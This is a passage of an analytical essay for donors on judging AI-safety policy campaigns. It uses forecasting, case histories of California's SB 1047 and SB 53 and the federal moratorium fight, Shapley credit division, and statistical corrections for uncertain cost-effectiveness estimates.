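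Stating a probability as a number also makes disagreements visible. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that roughly a thousand times too high to be optimistic, and they take her remark as evidence that people don't understand such numbers. But if Khan had said only that the risk was low, they might have seemed to agree with her.

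A donor can also test numbers for consistency without waiting for any outcome. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million. When asked about warning signs, they give a 1% chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control and cause deaths within five years, and say that such an event would raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000. These answers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a 1 in 1,000 risk already implies at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, ten times the original figure. The test can't show which of the three numbers is wrong, but it can reveal that someone gave a tiny probability only to express disbelief.

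The dispute is mostly about how people will use the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a government that restricts companies because of a survey figure of 10% that it can't explain to the people affected. They don't object to private decision-makers, such as the donor, using such forecasts. But the donor is paying for a campaign to make Congress act, so the objection applies if the campaign's argument depends on the 10%. The objection is much weaker against a law that makes developers report incidents, which could be worth having at almost any level of extinction risk.

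### Which parts of the formula can be checked

The argument against extinction probabilities doesn't apply to forecasts of whether a policy will be adopted. Forecasters can draw on thousands of earlier bills and use the known steps of legislative procedure as a crude model, and they learn the outcome within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting events of this kind, such as AI benchmarks and economic effects, because success in forecasting some of them is evidence about forecasts of the rest. The four decisions above are too few to show that anyone is good at forecasting AI laws, but forecasters can build a longer record.

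Forecasters can also be scored on parts of the next factor, whether anyone carries out the law. For example, in Good Judgment Open's *Before 14 November 2026, will a New York state or US federal* (2025), forecasters predict whether a court will stop New York from enforcing any part of the RAISE Act. Similar questions could cover whether an agency hires staff, or how many developers publish the required safety plans.

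Nobody can write such questions for the share of the risk that the law removes, and the baseline risk is nearly as hard to check. If no catastrophe happens, the baseline risk could still have been 10%, or it could have been 0.01%.

In the donor's example, the choice between those two numbers determines whether the gift is expected to save more lives than the health charity. With the other invented factors unchanged, the gift saves an expected 800,000 lives times the baseline risk, so it matches the health charity's 100 lives when that risk is 1 in 8,000. The median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament was about 30 times that risk, but some of the lowest estimates may have been below it.

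## Case histories and the question of who made the difference

Forecasters can build a track record of predicting whether bills pass, but not of predicting whether they would have passed without a particular campaign, because no one can observe that outcome. Case histories try to infer what would have happened from what people did, when they did it and the reasons they gave.

Counting a group's wins doesn't show how many results it changed. In the 2026 midterms, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First, its pro-regulation rival, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 41 winners would have won anyway, it changed one result, and Public First could have changed several despite its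 lower success rate.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September because the tech industry objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes SB 1047 as a narrow bill that much of the industry still fought as hard as it could. Anyone evaluating the campaign that autumn would have rated it a complete failure.

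After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. The group reported in June 2025. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, is meant to implement the group's recommendations. He might never have convened the group if the legislature hadn't passed SB 1047, so the failed campaign probably deserves some credit for the later law.

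Three organisations officially sponsored SB 53: Economic Security California Action, the Secure AI Project and Encode, a small advocacy group. Encode lists the law among its wins and says it "helped pass" the law. That is probably true, but a donor can't tell from it what would have happened if Encode had not been involved.

Factors other than the sponsors' work could explain why Newsom signed SB 53. The bill required much less than SB 1047 would have. Late amendments, listed in a California Legislature analysis, removed independent audits that would have been required from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. According to a California Senate press release, the bill codified commitments that companies had already made voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed it, and La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company would have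 preferred federal rules but expected the technology to advance before Washington acted. Project Liberty, summarising Politico's reporting, says that Wiener and Newsom were both eager to claim a landmark law. Newsom might therefore have signed a bill this mild even after a much weaker campaign.

SB 1047 may also have had downsides. If Wiener had started with something like SB 53, California might have had its law a year earlier. The fight over SB 1047 may have helped create organised opposition, though that opposition may have had other causes. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) dates the launch of Leading the Future to August 2025, a month after the industry's defeat in the Senate. The network also had a model to copy, a cryptocurrency fund that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. We can't tell from the dates alone which of these mattered.

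California has since restored some of what SB 53 left out. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems, though neither requires developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Any assessment of the SB 1047 campaign therefore depends on when it is made, and was still changing in 2026.

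### The moratorium on state AI laws

SB 53 would have been worth little if Congress had passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The White House and the leaders of both chambers supported the provision, and it seemed on its way to passing, according to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bills ban*. It collapsed within about two days.

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes the moratorium's last three days in the Senate. On Sunday 29 June 2025, Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of it. The moratorium would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of artists' likenesses. That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis concluding that the text might not protect those laws. On Monday, advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders,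 while the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. Late that day she abandoned the deal, and on Tuesday the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Many people claimed a share of the credit. MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, writes that Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organise a coalition of over 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators. Demand Progress (2025) says it led a coalition of more than 140 groups. Encode calls itself instrumental and cites open letters representing more than 150 organisations. These three counts of groups add up to more than 420, but many groups were probably counted more than once. NCOSE's *Victory dangerous AI moratorium struck down* credits advocates for online child safety, including NCOSE. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes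 AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* is mostly about the efforts of Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. Davis told AP that he had texted President Trump and advised him to stay neutral.

Transformer gives AI safety groups a lot of the credit but doesn't count the result as a victory for AI safety. Blackburn had accepted the deal when she thought it spared child-safety laws, and Transformer says a moratorium covering only laws against extreme risks would probably have passed. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that hardly anyone voiced worries about catastrophe, although such worries may have mattered in the background. The donor can learn only so much from this case, because a federal frontier AI law would need its own supporters, and people who opposed the moratorium to protect children or musicians may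 not support it.

The outcome may have been close despite the lopsided vote. According to the same post, Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, said that senators arranged the near-unanimous vote to save face once the moratorium was lost. Republicans held 53 seats, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* names three Republican senators besides Blackburn who rebelled. If those three had joined all 47 Democrats and Blackburn had not, the amendment would have failed on a 50 to 50 tie. Hers would then have been the deciding 51st vote, unless at least one other Republican was also ready to defect.

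### What the defeat led to

The moratorium's supporters tried other routes. By November 2025 they were seeking to add it to the annual defence bill, UnHerd (2025) reported. The president's December order against state AI laws threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A White House framework followed in March 2026, and in June a House draft proposed a three-year freeze, which 203 state lawmakers opposed in a joint letter.

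None of these efforts had produced a federal statute by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, while the Justice Department and the AI company xAI were suing over it and before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have achieved in one state part of what the moratorium would have done in all of them. (Colorado's legislators may also have had reasons of their own.)

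In Congress, the trend has gone the other way. Lau and colleagues note that Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to leave stronger state laws in place and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. One commentator quoted by Transformer thought the moratorium had awakened a new populist coalition against the industry. If so, its backers would have been better off not attempting it.

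Winning can provoke opposition too. In June 2026, Leading the Future spent $8 million helping to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. NDTV Profit reports that the result mobilised AI safety advocates, and that OpenAI's president withdrew a planned $25 million donation to the network after a backlash from employees. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The networks may have held back from those races as much because of public anger about data centres as because of the Bores race.

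### Weighing the evidence with process tracing

Political scientists use *process tracing* to choose between explanations of a single case. They list the rival explanations, work out what evidence they would expect to find if each were true, and then look for it. Evidence favours an explanation only to the extent that it is more likely if that explanation is true than if it is false.

Suppose the donor begins with a 10% chance that a campaign was decisive, meaning that the result would have been different without it. The donor then learns something that is three times as likely if the campaign was decisive. In 100 such cases, the campaign is decisive in 10. If this evidence turns up in 60% of those cases and 20% of the other 90, it turns up 6 times in the first group and 18 times in the second. The campaign is therefore decisive in 6 of the 24 cases with the evidence, or 25%. The same calculation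 in odds is:

> **new odds** = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the campaign was decisive ÷ chance of it if not) = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3

A press release claiming credit is much weaker evidence. If groups issue one in 95% of the cases where they were decisive and 80% of the cases where they weren't, a release raises the probability that the group was decisive from 10% to only 12%.

The timing of LawAI's analysis is more useful evidence. If Blackburn had abandoned the deal before LawAI published, the analysis couldn't have changed her mind. Political scientists call this a *hoop test*, meaning that failing it rules out an explanation but passing it adds little support. The analysis passes, but so do the calls from Bannon and Davis, which came on the same day. Blackburn said the wording of the deal was unacceptable, which fits the legal analysis slightly better, though she might have said the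 same if she was giving in to angry conservatives.

A message from her staff that cited the analysis, sent before anyone had heard from Bannon, would be a *smoking gun*, because it would be very unlikely to exist if the analysis had played no part. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the analysis played no part, since Senate offices rarely publish their internal messages.

The donor also needs to check whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Three independent pieces, each three times as likely if the campaign was decisive, would raise the probability that it was decisive from 10% to 75%. But three news stories that all rely on the same lobbyist's account count as one piece, and would raise it only to 25%.

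Even a convincing account of why Blackburn switched would not be enough to show that the analysis was decisive, because the moratorium might have failed anyway. To use invented numbers, if there is a 40% chance that the analysis changed her mind, and a 50% chance that the moratorium would have survived if she hadn't switched, the chance that the analysis was decisive is 20%. The second probability is harder to estimate because it depends on what other senators would have done in a vote that never took place.

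### Dividing the credit

Even if we knew exactly what each group contributed, there would be no single fair way to divide the credit. Suppose SB 53 would have failed if any one of its three sponsors had stayed out. Each sponsor could then truthfully say that the law wouldn't have passed without its support, and a donor who added up their claims would count three laws instead of one. If instead any one sponsor could have got the law passed alone, none of them was decisive, and the donor would count zero laws.

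The *Shapley value* avoids this by making the shares add up to the whole. In the calculation, the groups join the campaign one at a time, and the group whose arrival turns failure into success gets the credit. Each group's share is its average credit over every possible order. Three groups can arrive in six orders. If all three are necessary, the last to arrive always gets the credit, and each group is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third. If any one group is enough, the first to arrive gets the credit, and each group again gets a third.

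| What the law needed | What is lost if one group stays out | Shapley shares (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | The whole law, whichever group it is | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any one group | Nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A, and either B or C | The whole law if it is A, otherwise nothing | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The middle column is usually the right one for a donor deciding whether to give, because it measures the difference the gift would make. Suppose funders value a law at $10 million, any one of three groups could get it passed, and each group needs $2 million. Once one group has funding, funding another achieves nothing. The second group's Shapley share would still be $3.3 million, so a $2 million gift to it would look worthwhile.

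The Shapley value is more useful when several funders are deciding at once. Suppose all three groups are necessary and each needs $4 million. Each funder could reason that its $4 million buys a law worth $10 million, and together they would spend $12 million on it. The Shapley value gives each funder a third of the law's value, about $3.3 million, which is less than the $4 million it would spend, so each can see that the project costs too much. This comparison no longer applies if two of the funders have already spent their money, because the last $4 million then buys the whole law. The Shapley value also suits a foundation that wants to report the results of many grants without counting the same law several times.

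The donor's 2% share of the campaign was an average that reflected uncertainty about whether the gift would be pivotal, rather than a division of credit. If the donor learned that the campaign already had all the money it could use, the estimate of the gift's effect would fall to nearly zero, even though a 2% share of the credit would not change.

### The search for a track record

A funder could avoid some of these problems by looking at many campaigns together. If policy grants had produced large benefits overall, it would matter less which group deserved credit for which law. In 2013 GiveWell, which researches the cost-effectiveness of charities, asked how often philanthropists had succeeded in changing policy, and whether that was often enough to justify the cost.

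GiveWell's *The track record of policy-oriented philanthropy* found many claimed successes but no systematic study of a large number of efforts. GiveWell had asked several experts, including Frank Baumgartner, who led the study of 98 lobbying issues, and concluded that it wasn't going to find one. The largest claimed successes were generally the hardest to evaluate. For example, before the Affordable Care Act passed in 2010, advocates had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades on everything from university research to encouraging television producers to include stories about uninsured people.

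GiveWell used an anti-smoking programme to show how much a cost estimate depends on the share of the result credited to the funder. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had spent about $700 million on reducing tobacco use, and its own evaluation estimated that this had reduced the number of smokers by between 5.3 and 14.2 million. GiveWell used a round figure of 10 million to get a cost of about $70 per person, which would compare well with its top charities, though it hadn't checked the inputs. The evaluation's range would put the cost between about $49 and $132. But if the foundation caused only a tenth of the 10 million reduction, the cost would be $700 per person. That share is hard to rule out because the foundation worked in so many states and through so many organisations.

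The closest thing to an aggregate figure came in a comment from Aaron Dorfman of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy. He wrote that his organisation had spent three years and about $1 million documenting 400 policy wins in seven places, and had found a return of $115 for every $1 in grants. GiveWell called this the most systematic attempt it had seen, but asked for more evidence that the groups had caused the wins. The committee's staff had checked the groups' roles with public officials, newspapers and state budgets. Such checks can confirm that a group took part, but they are much less useful for learning whether the policy would have passed anyway. If a quarter of the benefits depended on the groups, the return would still be about $29 for every $1, but if only 1% did, it would fall to about $1.15.

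Animal Ask's more systematic review of the lobbying literature, nine years later, ran into similar trouble.

GiveWell was still optimistic, partly because becoming a significant player seemed to take less money in policy than in direct aid or scientific research. That may no longer be true of AI policy, where two rival networks spent more than $110 million on a single election. It may still hold for less crowded work, such as the legal analysis that LawAI published overnight.

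### Whether the laws have changed what developers do

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

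Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law. There appear to have been no public enforcement actions since, which could mean that developers are complying or that nobody is checking closely. Companies have published frameworks, but they would have published similar documents without the law if they were already doing most of what SB 53 requires, as the bill's press release suggests. In that case, the law's main effect would come later, when it stops a company from abandoning one of its commitments.

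The evidence on the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models has the same gap. In July 2025, the European Commission refused to delay the AI Act even though the heads of large European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. Under the Act's original timetable, developers' duties began that August, but the Commission couldn't fine them until August 2026. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice may behave more cautiously than those that didn't, but they were probably more cautious before they signed.

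SB 53's revenue threshold allows a slightly better comparison. Developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't have to publish a safety framework, even if their models are just as large. Researchers could check whether companies change what they publish when they cross that threshold. Few companies are near it, though, and one that crosses it may also be selling in Europe, so it could be publishing a new safety document partly because of EU rules.

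## How small estimates behave in cost-effectiveness models

Analysts can rarely tell from case histories how much a campaign raised the chance that a law passed. They need a figure to compare campaigns, so they usually guess a range and build a cost-effectiveness model around it. Two published models of political advocacy show how much the result can depend on that guess.

### Two models of political advocacy

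The first model accompanies a review of research on lobbying Congress. Its author made three main assumptions: lobbying for a policy costs between $20,000 and $10 million, it raises the chance that the government implements the policy by between 0 and 5 percentage points, and an implemented policy saves between 1 and 100 million years of healthy life. The author meant each range to have a 95% chance of containing the true value, and kept the second range low because most policies have very little chance of success to begin with. The model also includes a 10% chance that the lobbyists are wrong about the policy and it does harm.

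A computer then drew thousands of random values from these ranges and calculated the cost of a year of healthy life each time. The median was $879. The 95% range ran from cases where the lobbying shortened people's lives to cases where a year of healthy life cost $28 million.

The second model covers climate activism in the US. Its authors considered a modest bipartisan bill, which would cut emissions by about 160 million tonnes by 2030, and a progressive bill, which would cut them by about 3.2 billion tonnes. They based the cost on the income of the Sunrise Movement, an activist group with a budget of about $25 million over five years. They then chose four sets of values for the effect of activism on each bill's chance of passing:

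| Case | Progressive bill | Bipartisan bill | Cost per tonne avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very pessimistic | +0.5 points | −5 points | emissions rise |
| Pessimistic | +0.5 points | no change | $1.53 |
| Realistic | +5 points | +1 point | $0.15 |
| Optimistic | +10 points | +5 points | $0.07 |

The authors call these values highly subjective and based them on their own research and on interviews in which they didn't press people for numbers. The result depends almost entirely on the progressive bill. If activism raises that bill's chance by 0.5 percentage points in the realistic case instead of 5, the cost rises from $0.15 to $1.23 per tonne. Cutting the bipartisan figure from 1 percentage point to 0.01 makes almost no difference.

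A donor who thought all four cases equally likely would average the tonnes avoided per dollar, which are −0.96, 0.65, 6.70 and 13.72. The average is 5.0 tonnes, or $0.20 per tonne, and about two-thirds of it comes from the optimistic case. If the donor ruled out the optimistic case, the average would fall to 2.1 tonnes.

### When spending and success are linked

A charity analyst who also models policy advocacy criticised the lobbying model for treating spending and the chance of success as independent. Suppose, for example, that half of all campaigns cost $100,000 and half cost $10 million, and that half raise a law's chance of passing by 1 percentage point and half by 4. If a simulation pairs costs and effects at random, a quarter of its campaigns will add 4 points for $100,000, or $25,000 a point. If only the expensive campaigns have the larger effect in reality, the lowest cost is $100,000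 a point.

The average campaign costs $5.05 million and adds 2.5 points in both versions, so funding every campaign would give the same result. But a donor who used the model to find bargains would be looking for campaigns that don't exist.

A donor also can't use a model like this to estimate what extra money would achieve. If spending and success really were independent, doubling a campaign's budget would have no effect on the law's chances. A reader of the climate model asked whether a 10% larger budget would add a tenth of the original effect. The reply was that applying the model to new donations would require that assumption, and that the assumption was dodgy.

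The analyst suggested building separate models for different situations, such as promoting a new idea, using a brief political opening or defending an existing law. The lobbying model's author agreed that this would be better.

### How errors multiply

Both models multiply uncertain numbers, as the donor's formula does. Suppose each of the formula's five factors is uncertain by a factor of 3, meaning the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being between a third of the estimate and three times it. Analysts often describe such uncertainty with a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve.

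If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. The uncertainty in the product therefore grows with the square root of the number of factors:

> **uncertainty of the product** = 3^√5 ≈ 12

The true probability would then have about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 12 of the donor's estimate of 1 in 100,000, or between 1 in 1.2 million and 1 in 8,600.

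If all the errors go in the same direction by the same proportion, the factor is 3⁵, or 243. This could happen if the donor took every number from the same enthusiastic campaign manager. Partly dependent errors give a factor in between, such as about 70 when the correlation between each pair is 0.5. Errors can also offset each other, for example if someone overestimates the baseline risk but underestimates how much of it a law would remove.

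This affects how likely the health charity is to be the better choice. The gift matches the charity's 100 lives if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 80 million, which is 1/800 of the donor's estimate. The chance that the true figure is that low is about 0.3% if the errors are independent and about 11% if they move together.

### Why expected value uses the mean

Suppose the donor thinks the gift's true effect is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1 million. The expected effect is the average of the two, about 1 in 20,000. To see why, imagine 2 million separate gifts, half with each effect. The million with the larger effect would prevent about 100 catastrophes and the other million about one, for a total of 101 in 2 million. A compromise of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times smaller than one estimate and ten times larger than the other, would be about five times too low.

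Expected value counts results in this way, so it uses the mean of the possible values. The mean of a lognormal distribution is always higher than its median:

> **mean** = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. For the five independent factors it is 2.46, so the mean is about 20 times the median. Greater uncertainty about each factor increases the ratio very quickly:

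| Uncertainty of each factor | Uncertainty of the product | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | factor of 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Factor of 3 | factor of 12 | 20 |
| Factor of 5 | factor of 37 | 650 |
| Factor of 10 | factor of 170 | 570,000 |

If 1 in 100,000 is the donor's median estimate, uncertainty by a factor of 3 raises the gift's expected value from 80,000 lives to about 1.6 million. The expected value rises only because the donor has admitted to knowing less about the campaign, even though they have learned nothing good about it.

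The formula is correct if the distribution is correct, but the mean depends heavily on the upper tail, where there is least evidence. With five factors each uncertain by a factor of 3, half of the expected value comes from the 0.7% of cases where the true figure is more than 400 times the median. In those cases, a $500,000 gift would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 240, which is hard to believe.

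Some of the values that raise the mean are also impossible. For example, tripling the 50% chance that agencies carry out the law gives 150%. Capping every factor at 100% lowers the mean from 20 times the donor's estimate to about 10 times. If the errors move together, the uncapped formula gives a mean 3.6 million times the median, which implies the impossible result that the gift lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3,600 percentage points.

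The lobbying model shows how easily this can go unnoticed. Its range of 1 year to 100 million years of healthy life was meant to be conservative, but a lognormal distribution with that range has a mean of about 620 million years, six times the top of the range. Dividing the model's average cost by its average benefit gives about 13 cents per year of healthy life, while the median is $879. Both figures come from the same assumptions, so lobbying can look mediocre or extremely good depending on which one a donor uses.

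About 99% of that average benefit comes from the best 1% of policies. The model gives lobbyists the same chance of success with those policies as with trivial ones, although policies that affect so many people would probably attract more opposition. If lobbying were 25 times less effective for the best 1%, the average benefit would fall by a factor of about 20.

The donor therefore needs to know whether each input is a median or a mean. If the 10% baseline risk and the other inputs are all means over everything the donor considers possible, and the inputs are independent, then their product is already the mean. Multiplying it by 20 would count the uncertainty twice.

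The median is still useful to the donor. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, surveyed 42 people about six steps leading to an AI catastrophe. Multiplying their average answers gives a risk of 18.7%, but after modelling the uncertainty in each step, the essay concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. The product of six probabilities is low if even one of them is low, so most combinations give a low risk and a few high ones raise the average. The essay recommends spending more to find out whether the real risk is high or low. For the donor, that could mean funding research before funding a campaign.

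### The optimizer's curse

So far the donor has considered one campaign, but most funders compare several and choose the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen option then tends to do worse than estimated. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is likely to be too high, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to rank first.

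Suppose several campaigns are equally good, and each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 12. The highest estimate will typically be about 8 times the true value with three campaigns, about 44 times with ten, and more than 400 times with a hundred. A funder who compares more campaigns should therefore expect the winner to fall further short of its estimate, though it won't necessarily be a worse campaign.

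The exaggeration is smaller if the campaigns differ a lot in quality, because the best one is then more likely to win on merit. (A correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007 changed their simulated figures for this effect, but the pattern remained.)

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, notes that an exaggerated estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally rough, the option with the highest one is still the best bet, but the decision can go wrong when some estimates are much rougher than others. For example, suppose each of the ten campaigns is actually worth a tenth as much as the health charity, whose value is well known. The campaign with the highest estimate will typically look more than four times as good as the charity, so the donor will make the wrong choice. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by titotal,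 explains the same problem for people choosing between charities.

Selection can affect even a donor who hasn't compared any campaigns, because an adviser may have looked at fifty and recommended the one with the highest estimate.

### Adjusting an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler proposed correcting estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine new evidence with a *prior* (what someone believed before seeing that evidence). In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky made a similar case to donors.

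He begins with restaurant reviews. Most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than an average of 5 stars from three. The website BeerAdvocate handled a similar problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each giving the site's average score of 3.66. By that formula, three five-star reviews produce a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

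Cost-effectiveness estimates have no number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the width of the uncertainty instead. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the formula for him:

> **adjusted estimate** = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + new estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

This formula averages the prior and the new estimate, giving more weight to the more precise one. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Analysts can apply the formula to the logarithms of quantities that vary by large factors.

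Suppose a donor estimates that a campaign is 1,000 times as cost-effective as the typical use of charitable money. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91. The typical use has a value of 1, whose logarithm is 0. On this scale, suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of options are within a factor of 2.7 of the typical one. The error has a standard deviation of 2.46, as it did for the product of five factors, so its variance is 6.05. Then:

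> **adjusted logarithm** = (0 ÷ 1 + 6.91 ÷ 6.05) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 6.05) ≈ 0.98

Converting back from logarithms gives an adjusted median of e^0.98, or about 2.7 times the typical value, down from the original estimate of 1,000 times. The adjusted mean, which matters for expected value, is about 4.1 times the typical value.

This is a much larger correction than most people would make by instinct. A cautious donor might cut the estimate by 90% and still think the campaign was 100 times as good as the typical option. Karnofsky objects to arbitrary discounts like this because they don't depend on how rough the estimate is or how far it lies from the prior.

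More evidence reduces the correction. If a second, independent analysis also found that the campaign was 1,000 times as good, the adjusted median would rise from 2.7 to 5.6. Ten such analyses would raise it to 74, provided they didn't all take the baseline risk from the same survey.

The adjustment also stops uncertainty from pushing the mean upwards, which it did in the earlier calculation. A rougher estimate now gets less weight, so the result moves closer to the prior. The calculations differ because the earlier one treated the donor's figure as the middle of the range of possible true values, while the adjustment treats it as a noisy measurement of a value that is probably closer to the typical one.

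### The choice of prior

Coverage Critic (2019) recounts that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser also recommended Bayesian adjustments and called the solution straightforward. The formula is simple, but using it requires choosing a prior. Karnofsky acknowledged that this choice brings back the reference class problem, and that nobody has reliable averages for the groups a charity might belong to. He thought explicit adjustments were usually impractical and that experienced judgment would often do better.

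The prior's shape matters as well as its average. Karnofsky's simplest example uses a normal prior, which makes extreme values extraordinarily rare, and assumes that the error in a claim is as large as the claim itself. Under these assumptions, a larger claim leads to a smaller adjusted estimate. In units of the prior's standard deviation, a claimed value of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claimed value of 1,000 to about 0.001.

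In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but argued that neither a normal nor a lognormal prior is right for such extreme claims. Past experience also suggests that a narrow prior puts too little probability on exceptionally good options. For example, vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charities in rich countries. Under the lognormal prior in the worked example, only about 1 in 17 million options would be at least 200 times as good as the typical one.

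A heavy-tailed prior makes exceptional options less rare. In one simple version, called a power law, options at least ten times as good are a tenth as common. The table shows how the same estimates change under different priors, with the same error as before. All values are multiples of the prior median.

| Prior | Estimate of 1,000 shrinks to | Estimate of 1 million shrinks to |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, options vary by a factor of 2.7 | 2.7 | 7 |
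| Lognormal, options vary by a factor of 7.4 | 16 | 240 |
| Lognormal, options vary by a factor of 20 | 62 | 3,900 |
| Power law | 5.4 | 2,400 |

For an estimate of 1 million, the choice of prior changes the answer by a factor of more than 500. (The power law has a problem of its own. Its mean is infinite, so before seeing any evidence the donor would have to give every option an infinite expected value.)

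Another commenter on the GiveWell post, David Barry, found a similar sensitivity for health charities. He assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved was in the best 5% and calculated a typical charity's cost per life saved. The result was $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but $260 if they differed by a factor of only 10.

The donor's own decision can change in the same way. Suppose the health charity is ten times as good as the typical option, and its record is solid enough to need no adjustment. The unadjusted estimate made the campaign 800 times as good as the charity, which is 8,000 times the typical value. The narrowest prior in the table shrinks that to a median of 3.6 and a mean of 5.5, so the donor should choose the charity. The next prior shrinks it to a median of 36, so the donor should choose the campaign. The two cases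 differ only in how much the donor believes charitable options vary.

The donor also shouldn't make the same adjustment twice. The earlier estimate that a bill has about a 10% chance of adoption was based on the success rates of past bills, so it already includes a prior. Shrinking the final product as if it were pure guesswork would partly repeat that adjustment. The case for shrinking is stronger for factors with no track record, such as the share of the risk the law would remove.

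### Too many steps and too few routes

Analysts can also make a product too small by splitting a plan into many steps and being slightly too cautious about each. Ten steps that each have a 99% chance of success have about a 90% chance of all succeeding. If an analyst is reluctant to go above 90% and assigns that to every step, the product drops to about 35%.

Another way is to follow only one route to the outcome. Suppose a frontier AI law has a 5% chance of passing as a separate bill, an 8% chance of passing inside the annual defence bill if the first route fails, and a 5% chance of passing after an accident if both have failed. The chance that it passes is:

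> 1 − (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

An analyst who modelled only the separate bill would get 5%. Similarly, a model of SB 1047 that stopped at the governor's veto would leave out any credit the campaign deserves for SB 53.

The survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* allows a rough comparison, because it also asked people directly for the overall chance of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI:

| | Product of the six average answers | Average direct estimate |
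|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| The 14 who called themselves experts | 29.6% | 39.1% |

The products are a fifth to a quarter lower than the direct estimates. One possible reason is that the six-step model counts only one path to catastrophe, while people answering directly may have included others. But if people who gave high answers for one step also gave high answers for the rest, multiplying the averages would give too low a figure even if the model covered every path. The direct estimates could also be too high, because people tend to overrate a vivid story whose individual steps they haven't considered.

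The gap here is small compared with the other uncertainties in the donor's formula. A much larger gap would be a reason to look for a missing route or an overly cautious step. A donor who gets 1 in 10 million by multiplying steps, but would confidently reject a bet at odds of 1 in 10,000, has probably made a mistake in either the estimate or the decision about the bet.

### When a percentage point matters

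Some people distrust small probabilities because their rule of thumb is that most real-world probabilities could be wrong by about one percentage point. Suppose one programme will certainly save 1,000 years of healthy life, and another has a 1.5% chance of saving 100,000. The second has the higher expected value, at 1,500 years. But if its true chance could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.5%, its expected value could be from 500 to 2,500 years.

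This is too strong as a general rule. The odds of winning a lottery are tiny, yet anyone can calculate them exactly from the rules, and weather records can support a very small estimate of someone's chance of being struck by lightning. The donor's 1 in 100,000 also came from multiplying larger numbers, so it would make no sense to add or subtract a percentage point from the final result.

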